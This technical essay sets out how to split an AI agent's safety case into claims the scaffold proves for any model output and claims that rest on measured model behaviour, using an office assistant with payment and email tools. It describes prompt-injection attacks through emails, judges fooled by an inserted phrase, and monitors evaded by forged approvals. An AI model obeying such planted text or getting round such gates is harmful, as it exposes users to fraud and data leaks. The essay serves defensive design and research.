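# Splitting the safety case for an AI agent into what holds for any model output and what rests on measured model behaviour

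## Two kinds of safety claim about an agent

An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Organisations that deploy agents need reason to believe these actions will do no serious harm. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out such reasons in a safety case (or assurance case), a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case for an agent contains two kinds of claim. Some follow from the surrounding software alone and hold whatever text the model produces. Others hold only as often as the model behaves well, so someone has to measure how often it does.

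### How an agent works

On its own, a language model can only read and produce text. To act, it outputs a tool call, which is a request, in an agreed format, to run a named function with given arguments. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model can only request a call, and the scaffold controls whether it runs.

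The agent runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user in plain language. Costa and colleagues write this loop as an eight-line program. At each step the planner, the part of the scaffold that decides what to send the model and turns its replies into actions, either queries the model, calls a tool or finishes. The model appears in the program only as a parameter, a function that takes a conversation and returns a reply.

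Their examples feature an office assistant with the tools read_emails, send_message and set_event. This section adds a fourth, pay_invoice, which pays a supplier from the company's account, with limits of €100 per payment and €500 per day. Suppose a user asks this assistant to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to her manager. The model replies with a call to read_emails. The scaffold fetches the three emails and puts their text into the conversation. The model then replies with a call to send_message, with the manager as recipient and a summary as the body, and the scaffold sends the message.

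Once the scaffold has fetched the emails, the model receives the user's request and text written by three strangers in a single string, and nothing in the system guarantees that it will take instructions only from the user. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in data the agent reads, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the assistant to ignore what it was doing and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An attacker with no password, only our assistant's email address, could similarly send it an email asking for €90 to go to a new supplier.

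Agents can also leak information even when there is no attacker, for example by sending a summary to the wrong Anna. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attributes security failures in completely trusted settings to errors in reasoning or execution, and describes prompt injection as making this existing problem much worse.

### The two forms

Write S for the scaffold with its tools, and S(M) for the complete agent that results when a developer plugs model M into it. A model-independent claim then has this form:

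∀M ∀E: A(E) ⇒ φ(S(M), E)

The claim is that for every model M, and every environment E in which the assumption A is true, every run of S(M) in E has the safety property φ (phi). M can be any function from conversations to replies, including today's model, next year's model, a model trained by an attacker, or an employee typing the replies by hand. E is everything outside the agent, including the contents of the mailbox, the people who write to it, the payment service and the operating system. A is the list of conditions that E has to meet.

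Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies. Costa and colleagues avoid this complication in their proof by assuming a deterministic model. A more general approach is to count the random draws as part of the model's input and require φ to hold for every possible draw.

For the office assistant, φ could be the condition that no payment exceeds €100 and each day's payments total at most €500. The scaffold keeps a running total T for the day. When the model requests a payment of a euros, the scaffold runs it only if a is greater than 0, a is at most 100, and T + a is at most 500. Requiring a to be greater than 0 prevents a request to pay minus €400 from making room for more spending. The check caps each payment at €100, and T starts the day at zero and no permitted payment can push it past 500, so φ holds after every step.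 This reasoning uses only the number a from the model's reply, and it works for every number. A includes the assumptions that all payments pass through this check, that the model cannot overwrite T, and that the payment service transfers exactly the amount requested.

φ need not concern money. With information-flow tracking, a technique that tags data with where it came from and who may see it, a scaffold can refuse to message outside addresses once a stranger's email has entered the conversation, again whatever the model replies.

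A model-dependent claim has a different form:

Pr over x drawn from D [ S(M₀) on input x satisfies ψ ] ≥ 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ

M₀ is now one version of one model with fixed settings. D is a distribution of inputs, the mixture of requests and mailbox contents that the testers take to represent real use. The property, ψ (psi), is usually one that no simple rule can check. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of runs in which the agent may violate ψ. δ (delta) is the largest acceptable probability that the testing method leads to a false claim. A false claim is possible because testers see only a sample of runs, and a lucky sample can make a poor agent look good.

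For example, we might claim with 95% confidence that, in at least 99% of runs on ordinary requests from the company's staff, the assistant with model M₀ pays only invoices that the company owes (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05). Established assurance practice uses both forms of claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which concerns systems with machine-learned parts, defines an assurance property as a logical or probabilistic proposition, or a quantity, tied to an attribute such as reliability.

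The two example claims concern the same tool, but neither can replace the other. The proof limits the day's losses through this tool to €500, but smaller losses are still possible. A fake bill of €90 for printer toner passes every check on the amount, and the company loses €90. The measured rate indicates how often the assistant pays bills it should not, so an estimate of the expected loss needs both the ceiling and the rate. The ceiling still holds under attack, but the measured rate may not, because attackers do not draw their emails from D. They try one wording after another until something works, so a failure rate of 1% on ordinary mail is no guide to the rate on mail written to cause failure.

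### Why leave the model out

A model-independent claim can be established without analysing the model. This is useful because nobody can work out a large language model's future behaviour by inspecting its trained weights. When a claim has to hold for every M, the scaffold can be treated as an ordinary program that sometimes receives an unpredictable string, much as a web server receives whatever strangers type into a form. Programmers have decades of experience in proving things about such programs.

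In the method *FCP* (2026) describes, developers write the scaffold's decision logic once, in a restricted part of Python, and run that code in the agent. They also translate it into Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and check by simulation that the two versions agree. In the proof, the model's proposed action is a free input, meaning it can take any value, so the result holds even if the model is obeying an attacker's email. The paper separates "enforced" rules, which hold for every proposal the model could make, from "delegated" rules, which it describes as the agent's residual trust in its model. This is nearly the same as the division between φ and ψ.

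*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) goes further and treats the model as a non-deterministic adversary, which may output anything, including the worst thing possible at the worst moment. According to the paper, a method that does not look inside the model can take no stronger stance, and guarantees about the model's expected behaviour add reassurance but cannot replace this assumption. The paper also holds that a proof cannot replace hostile testing of the running gate, which may differ from the gate in the proof.

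Claims that the assistant is useful have to rest on measured model behaviour, because a claim that holds for every model M must also hold for one that answers every request with "I'm afraid I can't help with that". Such a model never makes a tool call, so it never overspends or leaks a message, and it satisfies every claim made so far about the scaffold. But it also never writes a summary, so "the manager receives the summary" cannot be a model-independent claim unless the scaffold can write the summary by itself.

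Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that an agent is useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, judges agents by their safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without breaking the safety property. In one study it discusses, of agents carrying out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. The reviewers warn that this result comes from a single study and needs replication, so the 5% figure deserves little weight. The gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks is more believable, because blocking an action does not show the agent what to do instead.

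### Guards around parts that nobody can verify

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Crenshaw's 2008 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois traces one influential answer, the Simplex architecture, to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by her supervisor, Lui Sha. Sha's design pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, highly assured one and switches between them, so that the system has the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

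Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program, Bubble Sort, is correct, but cannot prove it of a fast and complicated one whose speed they want. They let the fast program rearrange the items only through a small verified object, which prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item and then checks that the result is in order. They also set a timer. If the fast program produces a correctly sorted list in time, the system uses it. Otherwise Bubble Sort sorts the items. Sha observes that this system is provably correct for all possible sorting components, even a human being. "All possible" here means the same as "for every M" in the first of the two forms.

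Real controllers are harder to check, because often nobody can determine whether a command is the right one. Sha's architecture instead checks whether the command would keep the system within its stability margin, the region from which the simple controller can recover. It rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and accepts the complex controller's other commands without proof that they are right. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real case. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, its secondary one derives from control laws that had flown on the 747 for over 25 years, and the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. Another of his examples, a patient recovering from surgery who can press a button for more morphine, is closer to the office assistant. Engineers can't verify the patient's behaviour, so the pump has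 to be safe however the patient uses the button.

Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The first condition also applies to agents, because a spending limit gives little protection if the model can edit the file that holds the day's total.

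The analogy fails in one important way. Bubble Sort can do the whole job, only slowly, so Sha can promise a minimum level of performance as well as correctness. No one has a small verified program that summarises emails, so when the assistant proposes an action that its scaffold rejects, the scaffold can only refuse. The assistant therefore gets the safety of Simplex but not its guaranteed minimum performance.

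*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this thinking to AI and describes two approaches. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI components as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems, some of which are conventional software with a high level of assurance. In the "trustworthy" perspective, engineers seek assurance of the AI components themselves.

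The case for guards starts from the traditional requirement that assurance rest on a thorough understanding of how each critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding out of reach for machine learning, and testing does not replace it. They write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. They add that further training can suppress a language model's harmful outputs only imperfectly, because the defects are huge in number and individually rare. A test suite will miss most such defects, but there are enough users that they will encounter most of them.

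The case for working on the components is that a guard often has to understand the world to do its job. A guard for a self-driving car needs to see the other vehicles, which takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore hold that both approaches are necessary and that real systems lie on a spectrum between them. Their 2025 paper puts general-purpose agents close to the end where nearly everything is AI, correctness is hard even to specify, and the checking will probably involve more AI. Even there they prefer what they call "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they describe aligning opaque models as an intractable problem. That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. Masses of rare defects are a good reason to doubt that training will ever make a model certain to behave, but not to doubt that it can make failures rarer. For failures such as a wrong deadline in a summary,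 nobody can currently offer more than a lower failure rate.

Enforcing the office assistant's payment limit only requires comparing two numbers. A guard against misleading summaries would have to understand the emails, and a guard that can do that is a second model with its own failure rate. A claim that relies on such a guard is therefore probabilistic, even if the software that calls the guard is simple and well tested.

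## Sorting the claims: which would survive a hostile model

A company that wants to deploy the office assistant starts with worries, for example that the assistant will pay a fraudster, send the salary list to the wrong person or miss a deadline. To build a safety case, the company's engineers turn each worry into a claim and decide whether to prove it from the scaffold or measure it on the model. They can't decide by topic, because claims of both kinds can concern the same tool, as the two about payments do. They can use two thought experiments to tell the kinds apart.

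### Two tests for each claim

The engineers begin by writing each hazard as a property of the system's actions. For example, they write "the assistant pays an account that is not on the supplier list" instead of "the assistant falls for a scam", because the scaffold can compare a tool call with the list, while nobody can directly observe the model being fooled. Text shown to the user also counts as an action, because a false "your tax bill is paid" can do harm without any tool call.

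One way to test a claim is to imagine replacing the model with an adversary that can output anything at any moment, and ask whether the claimed property could fail. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes signed records for passing security information between the parts of an agent, lists what such an adversary may produce: arbitrary operations, arguments, destinations, tool names, requests to delegate, retries and explanations. A hostile model can attach a convincing reason to any request, so the design never treats explanations as authority.

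A claim survives a hostile model only if it holds when every model in the system is hostile at once. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which uses a programming language's type checker to restrict what agent-written code can do, treats the cloud model as hostile, even fully cooperating with an attacker. But the system's trusted components include an optional local model that processes classified content. A safety case for such a system needs a separate entry for what happens if the local model misbehaves.

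A claim passes only if an argument covers every possible sequence of outputs, because a single bad sequence is enough to fail it. Engineers who test the scaffold with a million random tool calls may find a failure, but they cannot show this way that the claim passes.

The opposite test replaces the model with an oracle, an ideal model that always does the user's work in the best way its conversation and tools allow. If the property can fail even then, the fault is in the design, and a better model will not help. Suppose the company runs two copies of the assistant side by side, and each keeps its own total of the day's payments. If both are ideal models and each pays €400 of genuine invoices, together they spend €800 and exceed the €500 daily limit, because neither can see the other's total. Missing information can also make an ideal model fail. A well-forged €90 invoice from a regular supplier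 looks just like a real one in the mailbox, so even an ideal model cannot tell them apart until the designers give it a way to look up orders.

The oracle has to do the work because an idle one would stay within every limit. This requirement also exposes limits that conflict with the job. For example, if a €600 invoice is due today, no model can pay it on time and stay within a €500 daily limit.

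A claim that holds even with the adversary is model-independent. A claim that holds with the oracle but fails with the adversary is model-dependent, and the safety case has to support it with measurements. If a claim fails even with the oracle, the design has a fault.

### From two extremes to the weakest assumption

The idea of testing a system with a learned component at its best and at its worst comes from Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. Their example is a car with automatic emergency brakes that has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, which a neural network detects in camera images. They analyse a simulated car with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe form a set U⁺ in the first case and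 a set U⁻ in the second. Safety depends on the network in the difference between the sets, U⁺ \ U⁻, which they call the region of uncertainty, so they search for dangerous images there. Starting conditions outside U⁺ lead to a violation even when the network classifies every image correctly.

An always-wrong classifier suits Dreossi and colleagues' aim of finding failures, but it is too weak for a proof, because a component that is wrong only some of the time can do more damage. Suppose the assistant's scaffold asks the model whether each incoming invoice has already been paid, and pays it if the answer is no. An always-wrong model would answer yes for every new invoice, so the company would never pay anything and could not pay twice. But if the model answers correctly when an invoice first arrives and wrongly when a reminder comes, the company pays the same invoice twice. The adversary in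 the sorting test must therefore be able to output anything, including the right answer when that helps it.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use an arbitrary component of this kind to study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. They first assume perfect estimates and find no errors, so the controller is sound. They then let the estimates take any value and find that the aircraft can leave the taxiway, so the claim that it stays within these limits is model-dependent.

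At this point they calculate exactly what the network has to get right. Starting from the error states, an algorithm works backwards through the steps that the network cannot influence and marks every state from which an error can no longer be prevented. The sequences of estimates that avoid these states make up the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety. In the notation introduced earlier, the weakest assumption W for a scaffold S and a property φ is the condition for which

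for every model M: S(M) satisfies φ ⇔ M satisfies W

The condition can be much looser than accuracy. In the coarsest version of the taxiing model, the network chooses among nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is far to one side of the line and turned sharply, three of the nine are safe, even though two of those three are wrong. The assumption is also small. It has 7 states for a controller and aircraft model with 99 states. For the largest version, with 92,709 states, the algorithm produced a 301-state assumption in about 82 seconds.

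W makes the sorting test more useful. If every model satisfies W, the claim is model-independent, and if no model that does the job satisfies it, the design is at fault. Otherwise, W is exactly what the engineers have to measure or a gate has to check. For the payment limits without any gate, W is the condition that every requested amount a satisfies 0 < a ≤ 100 and T + a ≤ 500. The scaffold has access to both a and T, so it can check W, and the limits then hold for every model. For a message to Anna, W is the condition that the recipient is the Anna the user had in mind, which the scaffold can't check because it has no record of which Anna the user meant.

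Păsăreanu and colleagues met the same obstacle. The full assumption for the aircraft mentions its true position, which the aircraft can only estimate from its camera. They therefore derived a stricter assumption that mentions only the estimates. A monitor can check this assumption during the run, but the assumption also rules out some safe sequences. Similarly, an assistant that cannot tell which Anna the user meant can ask for confirmation of every message to either Anna, or it can let the model choose between them.

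### What a monitor can enforce

A gate turns a model-dependent claim into a model-independent one, so engineers need to know which claims a gate can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) answered this for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* does nearly the same. It suspends each tool call, works out the state that would follow, and either runs the call or blocks it and returns feedback to the agent.

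Such a mechanism has access to only one run at a time, and only to the steps taken so far. Schneider derives three conditions from this. Whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later may repair it, because the run might end at that moment. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after the program has read a file, and a monitor can enforce it by recording only whether a file has been read. A rule against messaging outsiders after a stranger's email has entered the assistant's conversation also requires the monitor to record only one fact.

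"The manager receives the summary" is not a safety property, because a monitor could never identify a step at which it was violated. However long she has waited, the summary might still arrive. Schneider makes the same point about a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver it.

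Adding a deadline does not make the claim hold for a hostile model. A monitor can tell when a ten-minute deadline has been missed, but it cannot stop time from passing to prevent that. It can limit the number of steps, which gives the weaker guarantee that the run ends. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent with this guarantee. Its controller gives each stage a fixed number of attempts, so every run ends with either an accepted answer or a refusal naming the stage that failed. This requires no assumption about the model.

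"The summary is true" falls outside for a different reason. Sending a false summary is a definite bad event, so the claim has the form of a safety property, but the monitor has only the text, which is not enough to determine whether the summary is false. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this distinction to an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate can use data it holds to check a daily cap for each recipient or a ban on sending after the user withdraws permission. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved people depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide.

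Ray also requires that a gate never interfere with acceptable behaviour. This rules out the trivial gate that blocks everything, but it also makes some policies unenforceable, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate cannot take back a payment it has let through, and if it blocks payments instead, it also blocks those that someone would have confirmed. A designer who controls the payment tool can avoid the problem by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives.

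Even an enforceable rule covers only the events that the monitor sees. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. The office assistant has at least two ways to send a message if the calendar service emails an invitation to each guest named in set_event. The monitor also needs to know who produced an event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object", and finds that rules that draw finer distinctions depend on records an attacker can write to. If the monitor accepts the word "approved" in an incoming email as an approval, an attacker can approve the payment by sending that email.

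Engineers also have to check that their rules make sense together, and the rule language affects whether software can help. Ray proves that if the language allows two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can decide for every set of rules whether the rules ever forbid anything. A program can decide this for a restricted language in which counters only rise. The assistant's daily total T fits this restriction as long as refunds do not reduce it.

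### The assistant's claims, sorted

The table below applies both tests to ten claims, assuming that the scaffold has the gates described so far and that the assistant's tools offer no other way to send or pay.

| Claim | With a hostile model | With an ideal model | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and calendar invitations go only to addresses on the permitted list | Holds: the scaffold compares each address with the list | Holds | Model-independent |
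| No payment exceeds €100, and one assistant pays at most €500 a day | Holds: the scaffold compares numbers | Holds | Model-independent |
| No message goes to an outsider after a stranger's email has entered the conversation | Holds: the scaffold remembers that it fetched the email | Holds | Model-independent |
| Every calendar entry has a valid date and ends after it starts | Holds: the scaffold rejects all other entries | Holds | Model-independent |
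| The run ends within 40 model calls | Holds: the scaffold counts the calls and stops | Holds | Model-independent |
| The message goes to the Anna the user meant | Fails: both Annas are on the list | Holds | Model-dependent |
| The summary agrees with the emails | Fails: the tool accepts any text | Holds | Model-dependent |
| Every action serves the user's intent | Fails: a permitted payment can be unwanted | Holds, if the request is clear or the model can ask | Model-dependent |
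| The manager receives the summary | Fails: the model can stay silent | Holds | Model-dependent |
| Two copies of the assistant, with separate totals, together pay at most €500 a day | Fails | Fails | Design fault |

The model-independent rows concern authority, destinations, amounts, formats and the order of calls, which the scaffold checks by comparing each tool call with a rule or a record of its own. The model-dependent rows mostly concern meaning, intent and truth. Checking these would require comparing the call with something the scaffold cannot read, such as the meaning of an email or the user's wishes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime built on this division, in which text that the model reads can change the tool calls it makes but not what it is permitted to do.

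Whether a claim holds for any model output depends on the system's design as well as the claim's topic. If the user picks Anna from a menu and the scaffold fixes the address before the model sees any email, the claim that the message goes to the correct recipient no longer depends on the model's behaviour. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it can no longer work out from an email who should receive a reply.

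Each "holds" is also narrower than it sounds. As Afoud and Wu point out, a gate accepts any error its rule does not cover, so a meeting on the 3rd of November passes the date check even if the user said the 4th. To prevent overreading, Eisenach and colleagues list what each guarantee rests on and what it leaves open. For instance, they prove that a file tool cannot name a path leading out of the agent's folders. They note that this proof concerns the text of the path, and that a separate check during the run deals with symbolic links, which can make an innocent-looking path lead elsewhere. The office assistant's table would benefit from a similar column. For permitted recipients, the entry would record that the proof concerns addresses on a list and that someone has to keep the list correct.

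### Mistaking a model's verdict for a proof

Claims are often sorted wrongly when the check is itself a model. Suppose the company adds a second model that checks each outgoing message for salary figures, and the scaffold blocks any message the checker doesn't clear. The claim that no message leaves unless the checker has cleared it would survive a hostile model. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the scaffold also proves that no message contains salary figures. That claim fails because the adversary replaces both models, and a hostile checker would clear every message.

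Eisenach and colleagues prove a claim of this smaller kind. Under their default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects cannot be undone and no permission confines them. The reviewer is another model with no tools, and if the two models do not find a safer way to do the work, a person decides. The theorem guarantees that the review takes place, but whether the reviewer judges well depends on the model.

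In tests, such judges help but miss some attacks. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes of a security benchmark, with and without a small model judging each call before it ran. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without the judge and in 4 with it. The judge also blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a smaller paired comparison, 5 attacks succeeded only when the judge was present, because blocking a call changes what the agent tries next. This is good evidence that one judge lowered the failure rate of one agent, but because four attacks still succeeded, a safety case can't claim that the judge stops attacks for every model output.

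An attacker can also attack the judge. Ray inserted one short, fixed phrase into the text that 11 judges read, without changing whether the request was harmful. For 8 of the 11, the share of harmful requests the judge missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The test used only 35 harmful instructions and a single cut-off score, so the exact figures are uncertain. But anyone who can write to the mailbox may be able to influence a judge that reads its contents.

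Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows when asking a judge several times makes the verdict more reliable. If a randomised check gives the correct verdict at least two times in three on every input, and the repeated checks are independent, a majority of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 99 checks the bound is about 0.4%. But repeated calls to one model are not independent, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of message will usually misread it again. Lu adds that agreement among repeated calls does not show that a learned judge's verdicts match the facts, which needs a separate argument.

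A theorem's assumptions can contain the same gap. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that no finite run of an adversarial model reaches an unsafe state, provided that the system correctly translates each of the agent's requests into the logic that a solver checks. Translating a €90 payment is mechanical, but if a paragraph might reveal a business secret, a correct translation requires deciding whether it does. The theorem assumes that this hard decision has been made correctly. If a model does the translating, the conclusion holds only as often as that model is right. Dantas and colleagues similarly find that verification assisted by language models is accessible and scalable but lacks formal soundness.

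### Splitting a claim too coarsely

The claim "no data leaks" is too broad to classify as a whole. Even if the scaffold limits messages to a list of permitted recipients, a hostile model can put the salary list into a message to a permitted supplier, so the whole claim can't be counted as proved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses how companies could deploy a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, gives a similar example: where the rules permit email, a planted instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. But classifying the whole claim as model-dependent would give up the parts that the scaffold could guarantee.

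The remedy is to divide the claim until each part gets a single verdict from the two tests. "No message goes to an address off the list" is model-independent. So is "no text labelled confidential appears in a message to someone who may not read it", if the scaffold labels data and carries the labels through every step, including the model's replies. The second claim covers explicit flow, in which data is copied into an output, and the corresponding guarantee is called explicit secrecy.

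Data can also leak through the choice of action, which is called implicit flow. An attacker's email might ask the assistant to propose a meeting on Monday if the merger is going ahead and on Tuesday if it is not. An invitation for Monday contains no confidential word, but the attacker can infer from the day that the merger is going ahead. Whether a leak has occurred depends on what would have happened in another run, which is why Schneider finds that no monitor that judges runs one at a time can enforce a ban on exactly these leaks. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all invitations to outsiders once the conversation contains confidential data. That rule is model-independent, but it also blocks harmless invitations.

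The remaining part concerns discretion about what to tell people who are allowed to see the data. The manager may have the right to read a colleague's whole personnel file, but a summary of the week's email should not mention the colleague's diagnosis. Every gate would let through a summary that did, because its recipient, label and format are all in order. Whether the detail belongs in the summary depends on what the manager needs to know, and the company can only measure how often the model gets that right.

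## Proving the part that holds for any model output

The claim about labelled text is one of several that make up "no data leaks", and it is hard to prove because the model can rewrite the text beyond recognition. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft deal with this in FIDES, a planner that labels all the data an agent handles and checks the labels before each tool call. Engineers can reuse the argument behind FIDES for other agents.

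### Labels and joins

A label is a tag on a piece of data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or who may have written it (integrity). Suppose the mailbox holds an email from Anna with the readers {user, manager, Anna} and an email from a supplier with the readers {user, manager, supplier}. A summary of both could reveal the contents of either, so only people who may read both emails may read the summary:

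{user, manager, Anna} ∩ {user, manager, supplier} = {user, manager}

The assistant may send this summary to the manager but not to Anna, who has no right to read the supplier's email.

For integrity, a label can list everyone who may have contributed to a text. The label of a combined text is then the union of its parts' labels. FIDES can also use a simpler scale with two values, T for trusted and U for untrusted, where anything computed from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is U.

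Both rules are examples of a join. ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, and the join ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair is loosely called a lattice, though a strict lattice also needs a second operation, which FIDES does not use. A smaller reader set is more restrictive, so S ⊑ R means R ⊆ S, and the join is the intersection. For the two integrity values, T ⊑ U and T ⊔ U = U. FIDES pairs the two kinds of label and joins each half separately. If both emails come from outside the trusted circle, the summary carries the label (U, {user, manager}).

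### The loop with labels

FIDES adds labels to the planning loop described earlier. In simplified form:

```
loop(state, store, message):
  state, action = planner(state, message)

  Query(history, tools):
    reply = model(history, tools)
    label(reply) = label(history) ⊔ label(tools)
    loop(state, store, reply)

  MakeCall(tool, args):
    if the policy forbids this call: stop
    store, result = tool(store, args)
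    new = label(decision to call) ⊔ labels of args
          ⊔ labels of all stored data the tool may read
    label(result) = new
    label(all stored data the tool may write) = new
    loop(state, store, result)

  Finish(reply):
    return reply
```

The store is everything the tools can read or change, such as the mailbox, the calendar and the record of payments. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted and public. When the assistant calls read_emails, the argument "3" is also trusted and public, but the tool reads the mailbox, so the result carries the mailbox's labels. The basic planner keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins each new message's label to it. Once a stranger's email enters the conversation, every later reply from the model, and every tool call in those replies, carries the label U.

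The Query step labels the reply without reading it. Nobody can tell which parts of its prompt a model used, so the scaffold assumes it used all of them. The resulting label is often too strict. For example, a reply about the weather becomes confidential if a salary list appears earlier in the conversation.

Other researchers have tried to relax the rule that a reply's label must reflect every message the model read. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply cannot copy anything from the messages left out, so its less restrictive label is correct for any model. They also describe a system, RTBAS, that can use a language model as a judge to decide which labels to pass on. If the scaffold keeps the original reply and accepts the judge's opinion about what influenced it, the label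 is only as reliable as the judge, and the claim becomes model-dependent.

### Two policies

The policy check compares the labels on a proposed tool call with the rules for that tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, calls the two main rules trusted action and permitted flow.

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, carries the label T.
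- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data with the readers S to the recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S.

The designer has to choose which arguments the rule checks. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues check only the decision to call a tool, even for bank transfers, and ignore the labels of the arguments. That would be too lax for the office assistant's pay_invoice. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice from Acme that contains an attacker's account number. The user wants to pay Acme, so the decision is trusted, but the money goes to the attacker. The rule for pay_invoice therefore has to require a trusted payee as well as a trusted decision.

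Permitted flow limits the damage from prompt injection by ensuring that even a hijacked agent sends data only to people who may read it. It does not stop the injection itself, so an attacker's email could still persuade the model to send a pointless message, provided the recipients may read everything in it. Trusted action prevents the hijacking of consequential calls, because the model has to choose them without any untrusted text in its conversation.

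### What the theorem claims

FIDES enforces a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Explicit Secrecy* to establish what taint tracking guarantees. Taint tracking follows marked data as a program copies it. Many security tools already did this, but it was unclear what policy they enforced.

To state the property, give every item in the store one of two levels, L if an outsider can see it and H if not. Two stores d₁ and d₂ are low-equivalent, written d₁ =L d₂, if they agree on every item at level L. Let g be the function that describes how a given series of steps changes the store. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every store d₁ and every series of steps it can take from d₁, with combined effect g,

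for every d₂ with d₁ =L d₂: g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

If the same actions are applied to two stores that differ only in their secrets, an outsider must not be able to tell the results apart. A send_message tool that attached the user's latest draft to every message would violate this requirement, because different drafts would produce different outgoing messages.

For agents, the formula misses an important kind of leak. Costa and colleagues treat the conversation as part of the program, so g contains each call's arguments as constants. Suppose the model reads a salary of €70,000 and tells it to an outsider. Then g puts the words "the salary is €70,000" into the outbox, and it still writes €70,000 when applied to a store in which the salary is €80,000. The outbox is the same in both cases, so the formula holds even though the agent has leaked the salary.

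FIDES does block this message, because the model's reply carries the salary's label and the outsider is not among its readers. But the guarantee comes from the labels, so a safety case should state it as a separate claim:

For every argument that the agent sends, each recipient may read everything that went into it.

"Everything that went into it" includes all the text the model had received when it wrote the argument.

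### The proof by cases

The appendix to the FIDES paper defines the steps of the loop and the property, but does not include a proof by cases. The proof below is reconstructed from those definitions, with the claim about recipients added. It assumes that the initial labels are correct, that each tool reads and writes only what its description declares, and that no tool copies secret stored data to a place outsiders can see. It also assumes that the model receives the company's data only through its prompts and that outsiders cannot observe those prompts.

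The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The invariant is that anyone who may read a value may also read everything that went into it. It is true at the start because nothing has been computed yet. There are then three cases.

A **query** does not change the store, so g(d) = d, and d₁ =L d₂ implies g(d₁) =L g(d₂). The model's reply can depend only on the history and the tool descriptions. The reply's reader set is the intersection of their reader sets, so anyone who may read the reply may also read the history, the tool descriptions and, by the invariant, everything that went into them.

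**MakeCall.** If the policy forbids the call, the tool does not run and the store does not change. If the policy allows it, let S be the readers of an argument that the call sends to the recipients R. The check has established that R ⊆ S. By the invariant, everyone in S may read everything that went into the argument, so everyone in R may too, which proves the claim about recipients.

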